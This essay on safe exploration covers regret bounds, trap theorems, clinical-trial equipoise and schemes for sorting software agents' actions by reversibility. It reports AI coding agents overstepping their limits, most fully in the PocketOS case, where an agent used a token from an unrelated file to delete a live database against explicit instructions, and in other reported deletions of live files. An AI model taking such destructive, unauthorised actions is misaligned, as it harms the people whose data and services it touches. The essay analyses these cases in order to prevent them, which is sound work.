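# When a learning agent may explore actions whose harms cannot be undone

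## Why learning requires risk, and what a trap is

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and changes its later choices accordingly. Examples include recommender systems, robots that learn to walk and many programs built on language models. Such an agent has to explore, which means taking some actions partly for what they will reveal, not just for their expected result. Most explorations that go badly do little harm, but a few do irreversible harm, a loss that no later action can undo, even if someone can compensate for it. Safe exploration is the field that studies how an agent can learn without causing such losses. Doctors have faced a similar problem for as long as they have tested treatments on patients.

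### Learning by trial

The usual mathematical setting is reinforcement learning. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe it as a loop. At each decision time the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps everything it has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In one of their examples, a phone app supports a person's health. The state might include heart rate and reported stress, the action is to send a prompt or stay silent, and the reward is some measure of health that the designers want to raise. At the start the agent does not know how the person will respond, and it sees only the consequence of the action it took.

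That gap in its evidence creates the tension between exploration and exploitation, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats as central to learning by direct interaction. An agent exploits when it acts on what it already knows. An app whose evening prompts work tolerably can keep sending them forever, but it will never find out whether morning prompts would have worked better.

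An agent can sometimes learn without acting in the real environment, and this is clearly better where it works. With a good simulator, the agent can test any action in any state. Gazi and colleagues cite a program that beat champion players of the racing game *Gran Turismo* after training entirely in simulation, where a crash does no harm. An agent can also study a fixed log of past decisions, though a log covers only what somebody has already tried. Both methods are of limited use when the environment is a particular person. Gazi and colleagues note that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away then limits how much the agent can explore.

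Chen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is also now a standard stage in training language models, and some researchers train exploration as a separate skill. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats autonomous exploration as a measurable capability of language-model agents and offers methods to improve it. Its broader impact statement recommends permission control, monitoring and human oversight of high-stakes actions, because an agent that is better at discovering tools and rules may also interact with its surroundings in unexpected ways.

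Theorists score a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a stated reference. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses the best policy as the reference:

regret over m steps = (expected total reward of the best policy for those m steps) − (expected total reward of the agent's policy)

A learner does well if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, m, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of k options ("arms") and no choice affects what is available next. In the worst case, no algorithm can keep its regret below the order of √(km). Ignoring constants, with ten arms that comes to 100 over a thousand steps and 1,000 over a hundred thousand, so the loss per step falls from a tenth to a hundredth. The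 agent never stops making mistakes, but they become rare enough to have little effect on the average, provided that the loss from each one is limited.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A trap is a state, or the action leading to it, from which the agent can never regain what was lost. The smallest example has two actions. Marcus Hutter stated it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and Osband and Van Roy give a version with three states in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016). The agent starts in the first state, where one action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 at every step for ever. The agent can never move between heaven and hell, and nothing at the start shows where each action leads.

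Suppose the agent takes action 1 with probability p. If action 1 leads to heaven, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T. If action 1 leads to hell, its expected regret is pT. These add up to T, so for any p at least one of them is T/2 or more, which grows linearly with T. Osband and Van Roy reach the same bound by assuming that the two worlds are equally likely. No algorithm can then have expected regret below T/2, even one that knows everything about the problem except which action is good. More computing power would not help, because the only observation that could show which action is good comes after the irreversible step.

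Real situations are seldom as bare as Heaven or Hell. An agent that has read about cliffs can usually recognize a cliff edge without testing it, but only because it brought that knowledge with it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, sort the known ways around the problem into three kinds: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, or let it ask a mentor (a person or trusted system that can tell it what to do). A safe option to decline, which Heaven or Hell lacks, also changes the problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain. The paper's cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, even though a single action can do arbitrarily large harm.

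### Assuming that errors are recoverable

Nearly all of learning theory relies on the first escape, often without stating the assumption. Plaut et al. and *Learning When Not to Learn* both criticize this. The assumption takes several forms.

The simplest way to remove traps is to assume that the environment resets. In an episodic problem, it returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, H. Heaven or Hell becomes easy under this rule, because an agent that tries an action and lands in hell loses at most H in reward and chooses correctly in every later episode. The assumption is accurate for a board game or a simulated car.

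Without resets, theorists usually require that the states be connected. Osband and Van Roy list several grades of connectedness. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other under any policy, and communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other. Some papers on safe exploration use "ergodic" for what Osband and Van Roy would call "communicating". Either condition rules out traps by definition. Such conditions are still in use. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls a learner "no-regret" based only on its performance in communicating environments. Leike's thesis has a looser condition, recoverability, under which an agent could follow the worst possible policy for a long time and then switch to the best one, and the future value it lost would shrink towards zero the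 later it switched. This is still a strong condition, and it generally requires an agent that looks further ahead as time passes, so that it has longer to repair the damage.

The remaining form is easier to miss because it leaves the traps in place and changes the scoring, comparing the agent with the best policy *from the state the agent has already reached*. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) introduced the best-known standard of this type. V is a policy's expected discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is the highest V that any policy could achieve given the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, the gap V* − V goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average over time, which allows occasional lapses to continue forever.

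Once the agent is in hell, its expected reward is 0. No policy can do better there, so the agent is performing optimally. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, John Aslanides points out that every policy satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality once the agent is in a trap. The standard also pushes the agent towards the trap, because an untested door might lead to a large reward. Leike's thesis sums up the position for environments without recovery in a line it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

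The assumption that every error is recoverable is reasonable for games and for much online advertising, where a badly chosen banner loses a few clicks. It becomes dangerous when people use an algorithm designed for such a setting in one with traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the more familiar assumption that noise is bell-shaped. A method that assumes bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has some other shape, whereas one that assumes every error is recoverable may fail catastrophically because its design ignores that possibility.

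### Destroyed or incapacitated

Their paper turns Ord's line into a theorem about agents in very general environments. An environment here is any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It need not restart or have a manageable number of states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all such environments. It also assumes that the true environment has "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, the value of near-maximal reward for ever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

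An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring forever in which a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε above zero. Otherwise, it is inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it ends up with no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because they think a capable agent in the real world nearly always has the means to destroy itself. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, so opportunities may keep arising, but in a dwindling share of the time.

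The proof rests on a lemma named "Try Everything". Suppose the agent has carried out some plan, such as jumping off a roof, nine times and never does so again, although it keeps coming across roofs. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one except that a tenth jump unlocks maximal reward forever. This environment is contrived but computable, and it fits everything the agent has seen as well as the real one does. If the agent were in it, the agent would pass up a value of 1 on every roof. By the No Heaven assumption, the value it actually gets stays short of 1, so the gap would never close, and the agent would fail the standard in an environment where it is supposed to meet it. The agent must therefore jump a tenth time. The same reasoning applies to every later jump, and to every other computable plan that the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out.

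If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000.

The theorem covers any event that can be defined over the agent's history of actions and observations, which can include the poisoning of a reservoir as well as the agent's own destruction. When the concern is harm to other people, this wider reading matters more than the one in the title.

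The theorem describes behaviour in the limit, so it gives no date by which a real machine would be ruined. Lattimore and Hutter had also shown that no asymptotically optimal agent is computable, so no running program meets the theorem's premise exactly. The paper's introduction goes further than the theorem when it extends the results to any agent that cannot rule out a computable environment in advance. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable environment by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward, rules none of them out, but the theorem does not cover it because it is not asymptotically optimal.

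Cohen and colleagues discuss this case with a small example of a Bayesian agent that gives up exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, against 0.5 for staying with action 0, so the agent never tries again. It may be missing the larger reward, and it can never be sure that it isn't. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he would never be able to find out.

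That restraint looks sensible, and the theorem is best read as an argument for it. If an agent can be ruined, a guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible in every conceivable world is the wrong thing to want. But the Bayesian agent gives up any guarantee that holds regardless of its starting beliefs. Leike's thesis constructs "dogmatic" priors under which such an agent never explores while its current routine earns tolerable rewards, and an agent whose prior is confidently wrong about which door leads to hell would walk straight through that door. Someone therefore has to supply the agent's starting beliefs, or provide a mentor instead.

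### The clinical trial

Medicine cannot avoid exploring either. Treatments that work in test tubes and mice often do nothing for people, or make them worse, so somebody has to take them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* identifies the central ethical question as when it is permissible to expose participants to risk for the benefit of others. It dates the start of modern clinical research to 1747, when James Lind, surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. He gave one pair sea water, though he thought it was a bad idea. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week.

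Lind's trial had six arms, the modern term for the treatments being compared, but it did not randomise patients, which means assigning them to arms by chance so that the experimenter's choices don't bias the result. The encyclopedia dates the first modern randomised, placebo-controlled trial to 1948, when researchers tested streptomycin against tuberculosis. Trials now follow a written plan, called the protocol, and test new drugs in phases. According to *Step 3*, a public guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, phase 1 takes several months and tests the drug in 20 to 100 people to find side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 tests for benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, which leaves six or seven of every 100 that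 started. Phase 4 monitors the drug after approval.

Researchers also look at results before a trial ends. *The Basics*, the US National Institutes of Health's introduction for volunteers, explains that they compare the arms at specific points and stop the trial if one treatment proves superior. Some trials also change their design along the way. *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, a guideline on the European medicines regulator's site, covers such changes, which the protocol must specify in advance and which are made in response to an interim analysis.

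Kuleshov and Precup, in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), quote a 1979 paper by Gittins and Jones that named clinical trials as the "chief practical motivation" for bandit algorithms. Villar, Bowden and Wason draw the parallel between trials and learning agents in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015): exploration is identifying the best treatment, and exploitation is treating the patients in the trial as well as possible. Trialists have nonetheless been slow to adopt the algorithms, according to *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025).

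The comparison with clinical trials is weaker for traps. A patient's death is irreversible, but the trial continues with the next patient, who has a separate body and history. In reinforcement learning terms, each new patient is a reset. This is why bandit mathematics fits trials well, but it is also a reason for caution, because a regret formula treats a death as one bounded loss among many, which later successes can offset. Trials therefore need ethical rules that the formula does not contain, including a requirement of equipoise, or honest disagreement among experts about which arm is better.

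A clinical trial that harms one patient can still learn from the next, but many learning agents have only one continuing history. If an agent that runs one power grid or one company's accounts falls into a trap, the experiment ends, along with whatever depended on it. Designers may build more agents like this. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn from one long stream of experience instead of disconnected episodes, as VentureBeat reported in *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. A trial also has a fixed size and end date, which limit how many people it can hurt before anyone knows the answer. An agent that keeps learning in use has no such limit unless someone imposes one.

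The people at risk also differ in whether they have agreed to it. NIH tells volunteers that taking part is their choice and that they can leave at any time. A pedestrian beside a self-driving car that is trying out a new manoeuvre has not agreed to the risk and has no way to withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people also impose risks on one another whenever they drive or get a dog, and that philosophers have written surprisingly little about when this is acceptable.

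## Sorting actions by whether their effects can be undone

Someone has to work out in advance which of an agent's actions might be traps, so that the agent doesn't have to find out by taking them. A software agent acts mostly by calling tools, for example to read a file, send an email or delete a database. Its designer can list these actions before exploration starts and ask what anyone could do to reverse the effects of each one. The answers depend on more than the action's name, and people often get them wrong.

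### Undoing, compensating and stopping

Being able to stop an agent quickly does not show that its actions can be undone. Suppose an agent is sending 10,000 invoices and somebody notices after the first 500 that the amounts are wrong. Stopping the agent spares the other 9,500 customers but does nothing for the first 500. The company can compensate those customers with corrections and refunds, but it cannot undo the sending, because people have already read the invoices and some have paid. Similarly, taking a patient off a drug ends the exposure but does not repair a damaged liver.

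Whether an effect can be undone also depends on whose loss is considered. After the refunds, the company's accounts balance, but a customer whose rent payment bounced may still be in trouble with the landlord. Cost and timing matter too, since a traveller may be able to cancel a ticket for free today, for a fee next week, and not at all after departure. Compensating someone for a loss does not reverse it, so many actions that look repairable do some irreversible harm, though it is usually small.

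### Reversibility classes for software agents

Several groups published schemes in 2026 for sorting the actions of software agents. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts them into four classes. An idempotent action, in the paper's sense, leaves the outside world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse; for example, deleting a file undoes creating it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some follow-up action leaves things in an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no such follow-up, or only one with a prohibitive cost. The scheme covers effects on the world, not the agent's own memory. A programmer can always restore an agent's memory to the moment before it sent an email, but this does not remove the email from the recipient's inbox.

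The same paper describes a whole task by its reversibility ratio:

reversibility ratio = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (all available tools)

A task with ten tools, eight of them idempotent or reversible, has a ratio of 0.8, which the designer knows before the agent acts. Zhai and colleagues are mainly interested in users who change their minds halfway through a task. If the new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, repairing its effects takes extra resources. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully meet them, however well it plans. In tests with simulated tools, an agent that learned of the change midway and rolled back to the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.79 for one that had the new instructions from the start. An agent that undid everything and started again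 scored 3.17, but it discarded about eleven finished steps per run, compared with fewer than one for the agent that rolled back only to the first conflict.

The ratio is a weak measure of danger. It counts tools, not how often the agent uses them, so an agent could spend all its time using the one irreversible tool in a task with a ratio of 0.9. It also gives a cancellation fee the same weight as the destruction of a company's only records. The paper uses the ratio to derive that a run of n steps will include at least (1 − ratio) × n costly actions on average, but this holds only if the agent uses its risky tools at least in proportion to their number.

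*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. Its main addition is R3, for actions whose effects somebody might reverse, but only with outside help or open-ended effort.

| What anyone can do afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to repair | Idempotent | R0 | Reading a file |
| Restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1 | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
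| Reach an acceptable state at a known cost | Compensable | R2 | Booking a ticket that carries a cancellation fee |
| Recover with outside help or open-ended effort | Compensable or irreversible, depending on cost | R3 | Changing who has access to a system |
| Neither restore nor compensate | Irreversible | R4 | Publishing a secret |

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever acted must be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Because of the third requirement, restoring a backup cannot undo a leak.

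They rated 536 tools that connect AI models to outside services. Of these, 333 change nothing, and 115 of the remaining 203 are in R4. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the reviewed ratings, 75 matched the drafts, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The definitions evidently leave a lot of room for judgment.

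The class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it in the address it requests. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore assigns R4 to any call that could send data outside, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs that included attacks, and in 29 of these they could identify the action that served the attacker. Their rule would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing.

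*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. It scores each action from 0 to 1 and gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole plan a score of zero. The software refuses anything below 0.8. On simulated customer-service tasks, it raised the average task score in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and subject area, and it often made the stronger models worse. The task score does not measure prevented harm, so some of those refusals may have been justified. But customers sometimes want an irreversible action, and an agent that refuses all such actions will not be much use.

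Few systems offer a way to undo their actions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that only 27 expose any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on bad stored information. None reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. They describe their collection as a scoped map, not a census, but most of their search rounds targeted rollback and related subjects, so the true share is unlikely to be much higher than 6%.

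### A procedure

With these schemes in hand, a designer can sort an agent's actions in roughly this order:

1. List every call the agent could make with any credential it can reach, including those the task does not need.
2. Write down what each call changes outside the agent, including what other people would learn from it and which services would stop.
3. For each effect, name the person who could reverse it, what they would need, what it would cost and how long they would have.
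4. Give the call the class of its worst effect, and treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible until someone shows otherwise. Waghmare and Sufi's software uses both rules.
5. Carry out the reversal on a realistic copy, after somebody else has made further changes, and check that their work survives.
6. Do the same for long sequences of calls, and repeat the exercise when the tools or the environment change.

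The first step is tedious, and it is the one that would have mattered most in the best-known accident of 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes the software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the accident to 24 April. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created that token to manage web domains,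 not knowing that it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action. But according to Crane, the agent had broken both the project's instructions and Cursor's own, which prohibited it from running destructive commands unless asked.

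Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the backups were lost with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The data was later recovered. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone, but adds that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, also reports that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps offsite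 copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The permanent data loss that many people still associate with this case did not happen, but restoring the data could not undo the loss of that Saturday.

Eleven days before this deletion, another customer, antjanlaban, had deleted the wrong volume with the same call and asked in the thread *Postgress volume lost* whether any snapshot existed. A Railway employee answered that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Nothing in the thread indicates that anyone tried to restore the data from the disaster copies. So as far as anyone could tell customers, the call was irreversible, although Railway's engineers could sometimes reverse it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, the deletion was never R1, because the customer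 could not restore the data alone. A careful designer would have put it in R4, and I don't think the later rescue makes that choice overcautious.

Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, so the data loss is close to R1 for two days after the call. Taking a live service offline would still count as R3, because that class includes any loss of availability.

### How the sorting goes wrong

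Agents have confused test copies with live systems in other cases besides PocketOS. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, a user told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a project, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) traces the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one. These are press reports of single accidents, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that being able to undo an action in a test copy gives little assurance until someone has used the agent's own credentials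 to check that nothing in the copy leads to the live system.

Backups can fail for reasons other than being stored with the original. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes a 2017 accident at the software company GitLab that did not involve AI. The company lost its production database, found that several of its backup systems were unusable, and recovered its data from a snapshot that happened to be six hours old. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a post on Railway's forum, mycal2 kept restoring backups and getting empty volumes. The data had been deleted before the oldest backup was made, so every backup accurately copied an empty database. Railway eventually rebuilt the records from the deleted data.

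On 4 November 2026, while renumbering pages, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, the law professor in Cross's headline. Dropbox's version history restored the files. That history survived because Claude had no access to it.

Whether a loss can be undone can depend on how it happened, even when the result looks the same to the owner. Some time after the PocketOS rescue, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for the same help after a command inside the database had deleted a business's bookings and financial records. The reply on the forum was that Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a volume, and this volume was intact, although the records in it were gone.

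Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, let another writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this returned the file exactly to its original state and erased the other writer's work. A procedure that merged the changes instead kept that work, but it stopped when both edits touched the same line. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup there also removes any newer backups.

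Irreversible harm is harder to catch when it builds up through small steps, because each step passes inspection. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* page. Suppose an agent alters a few customer records every night. Anyone could reverse each night's changes the next morning. But if nobody notices for four months, every remaining backup contains the early changes, and the original records are gone even though the agent never took an irreversible step. A score based on the weakest step, like the one in *POLAR*, cannot reflect this loss, because adding further reversible steps never lowers it.

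Permissions can drift in the same way. Ding and colleagues cite work on routine interactions that gradually make an agent ask for confirmation less often and do more without being asked. An administrator can revoke a permission in seconds, but that doesn't undo what the agent did with it. Limiting total change since the last successful test restore would help with the records, though somebody has to choose the limit.

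### The value of keeping options open

An irreversible action has a drawback beyond its direct effects, because it removes the chance to decide later with better information. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this problem for the development of natural land. A developer who leaves a valley wild can still build there if its value as wilderness turns out to be low, but nobody can restore the valley if the developer builds and that value turns out to be high. According to a reading list from The Maxwell School at Syracuse University, the paper's result is that irreversible conversion should go more slowly when the future value of what it destroys is uncertain. Henry published a related result the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and economists now call it the irreversibility effect.

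For example, an irreversible action might be worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Waiting lowers the total by 1 but reveals which value is correct.

Act now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

Wait, then act only if the news is good: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

Acting now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth 3.5 more, even to an agent with no dislike of risk. Avoiding the bad case is worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 and accounts for the entire gain, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 4.5 in value.

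If someone can undo the action, at a loss of c, as soon as it turns out badly, acting now is worth 7 − 0.3c, which beats waiting whenever c is below about 3.3. Trying an action is therefore usually the best way to learn how it turns out when it can be undone with little loss. This is the practical reason for sorting actions by reversibility. An agent that asks for permission before every action wastes time on those where a mistake would do almost no harm.

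Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose waiting allows the agent to run a test that never raises a false alarm but detects a bad case only with probability d. Waiting is then worth 1.5 + 4.5d, which is more than the value of acting now if d is above roughly 0.22. Even a simulator that misses three-quarters of the bad cases would be worth using here.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applies this kind of reasoning to investment when the spending is largely irreversible and the firm can delay it. Waiting can also remove options, as it does for a patient with a fast-growing tumour, so a designer should also classify doing nothing by whether its effects can be undone. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails in theory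 when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now against benefits later.

The advantage of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. If the agent can learn the truth only by acting, waiting lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it no new information. It then faces the same gamble, now worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. That leaves two options, to act at once for 2.5 or never to act, for 0. Acting has the higher expected value but carries a 30% chance of a permanent loss, which waiting does not reduce. Heaven or Hell has this structure too.

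Medicine can do better because it has many patients. Suppose 100 patients face the same gamble, the outcome would be the same for all of them, and one patient's result is enough to reveal it, though in practice one result rarely is. Treating everyone at once has an expected value of 250. Treating one patient first, and the other 99 only if that goes well, has an expected value of 2.5 + 99 × 7 = 695.5. The first patient takes the same gamble as before, so the gain goes to the other 99. An agent with a single continuing history has no equivalent group to benefit from its first trial.

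## Deciding whether the experiment may begin

Before one patient goes first for the benefit of 99 others, someone has to decide whether it is right to offer that patient the gamble. Research ethics has several tests for this decision, and designers of learning agents can use most of them. Equipoise is the best known of these tests and the easiest to misapply to a machine.

### Individual and clinical equipoise

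A doctor who runs a trial has two commitments that can conflict. As a scientist, she wants reliable evidence for future patients, which usually means assigning treatments at random. As a doctor, she owes the patient in front of her the treatment she thinks best. Charles Fried argued in 1974 that if she is uncertain which treatment is better, she doesn't knowingly disadvantage anyone by letting chance decide. This balanced uncertainty in the mind of one investigator is called individual equipoise.

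*Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2017) finds three faults in this standard. First, it blocks trials that medicine badly needs. In the dispute over high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for end-stage breast cancer, many clinicians were convinced that the aggressive treatment was better, while others thought it more likely to harm than to help. If no clinician was evenly balanced between the two views, none could have run the trial that would settle the matter. Second, the standard ends trials too early, because the first few results tip the investigator's beliefs one way long before the evidence could change anyone else's practice. Third, it permits worthless trials. A doctor with solid evidence that two drugs work equally well is evenly balanced between them, so she could go on randomising patients and learn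 nothing.

In 1987, Benjamin Freedman proposed looking for the uncertainty in the profession instead of in the individual investigator. Clinical equipoise is honest disagreement among informed experts about which arm is better for the people concerned, though each expert may hold a firm opinion. Patients would have received different treatments anyway, depending on which doctor they saw, so random assignment gives nobody a treatment that the profession rejects. London turns this into a working test, under which an arm is admissible for a patient if at least one informed, expert community would recommend it for that patient.

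James Lind, for example, was not in individual equipoise during his trial on HMS *Salisbury*, because he gave two sailors sea water against his own judgment. But the experts of his day had not agreed on a treatment for scurvy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that on Freedman's view, Lind's opinion was only a personal preference and did not make the comparison wrong.

To apply the test, somebody must decide when a minority of experts no longer counts as reasonable. London accepts that this is a pressing problem, and that the minority has sometimes been right.

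### London's principles and a learning agent

London connects clinical equipoise to five principles. One concerns shifting patients between arms as results come in. The other four apply before the first patient enrols, and each has a fairly direct equivalent for a learning agent.

*Social value* requires that research can reasonably be expected to produce information that supports better treatments or practice. For an agent, this means that the answer should be able to change a later decision and that nobody can simply look it up. Some exploration methods reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but a state that is new to the agent may not interest anyone else. An agent that deletes a storage volume to find out whether the backups disappear too will learn the answer, but the hosting company's engineers could have told it.

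*Concern for welfare* forbids giving a person something known, or credibly believed, to be worse than another available option. For a machine, "known" has to include what people know. Otherwise a designer could satisfy the principle by keeping the agent ignorant.

Under *No impermissible gambles*, if it would be wrong to give someone treatment C outright while A is available, it is also wrong to enter that person in a lottery that could assign C, however small the chance. Of the four principles, this one has the clearest consequences for software. Under a common exploration rule, the agent ignores its own estimates in a small share of steps and picks from all its actions at random. With 20 actions and a random pick in 5% of steps, it will choose any given action by chance in 0.25% of steps. Over 1,000 steps, it has about a 92% chance of taking that action at least once. If the action is a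 deletion that no competent operator would order, lowering the 5% only postpones it. The designer has to remove the action from the list before exploration starts, which requires someone to have already sorted the actions by whether their effects can be undone.

*Equal regard* forbids showing less care for some participants to advance science or help others. An agent might explore mostly on new users because it knows least about them, or because the company loses least if they leave. Either way, one group carries the risk while everyone else gets a better product. Joh (2025) makes this complaint about the algorithmic surveillance tools that police departments adopt, which Joh regards as uncontrolled experiments on people. Joh points out that police often introduce these tools in low-income communities of color, where past experimentation makes concerns about them particularly sensitive.

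### Whose uncertainty counts

A learning agent is uncertain about nearly everything at the start of its training. If its own uncertainty were enough to justify an experiment, it could try almost anything at that stage, and its freedom to experiment would shrink as it learned. Applying individual equipoise to a machine comes close to adopting this rule.

The PocketOS deletion illustrates the mistake. The agent guessed at something Railway's staff knew, and it is hard to imagine a competent engineer recommending the deletion as a fix. An agent whose uncertainty doesn't reflect disagreement among experts should ask someone. Clinical equipoise justifies an experiment only when the people who know most about the question still disagree after looking at the same evidence, so that asking them would not settle it.

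Training several models and treating their disagreement as equipoise is a poor substitute for a community of experts. Models trained on the same data can disagree because there is too little of it, and they can all be missing the same fact. The experts in London's account know the relevant evidence, and their profession recognises them as giving diligent care. Any of them would be permitted to treat the patient directly, which is why it is permissible to choose among their recommendations at random. Nobody has given a set of partly trained models that standing. Their disagreement is still useful as a signal that the agent should stop and consult someone.

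Averaging the opinions of real experts into one set of beliefs does not work either. London's objection is that the averaged "agent" can make recommendations that none of the experts would accept, and gives the example of a treatment decision in New York that changes with the weather in Beijing. Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that it is hot in Beijing today and a 90% chance that treatment A is better than B. A second expert puts both at 10%. Each considers the two questions unrelated. Their average gives A a 50% chance of being better:

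Chance that A is better: (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5

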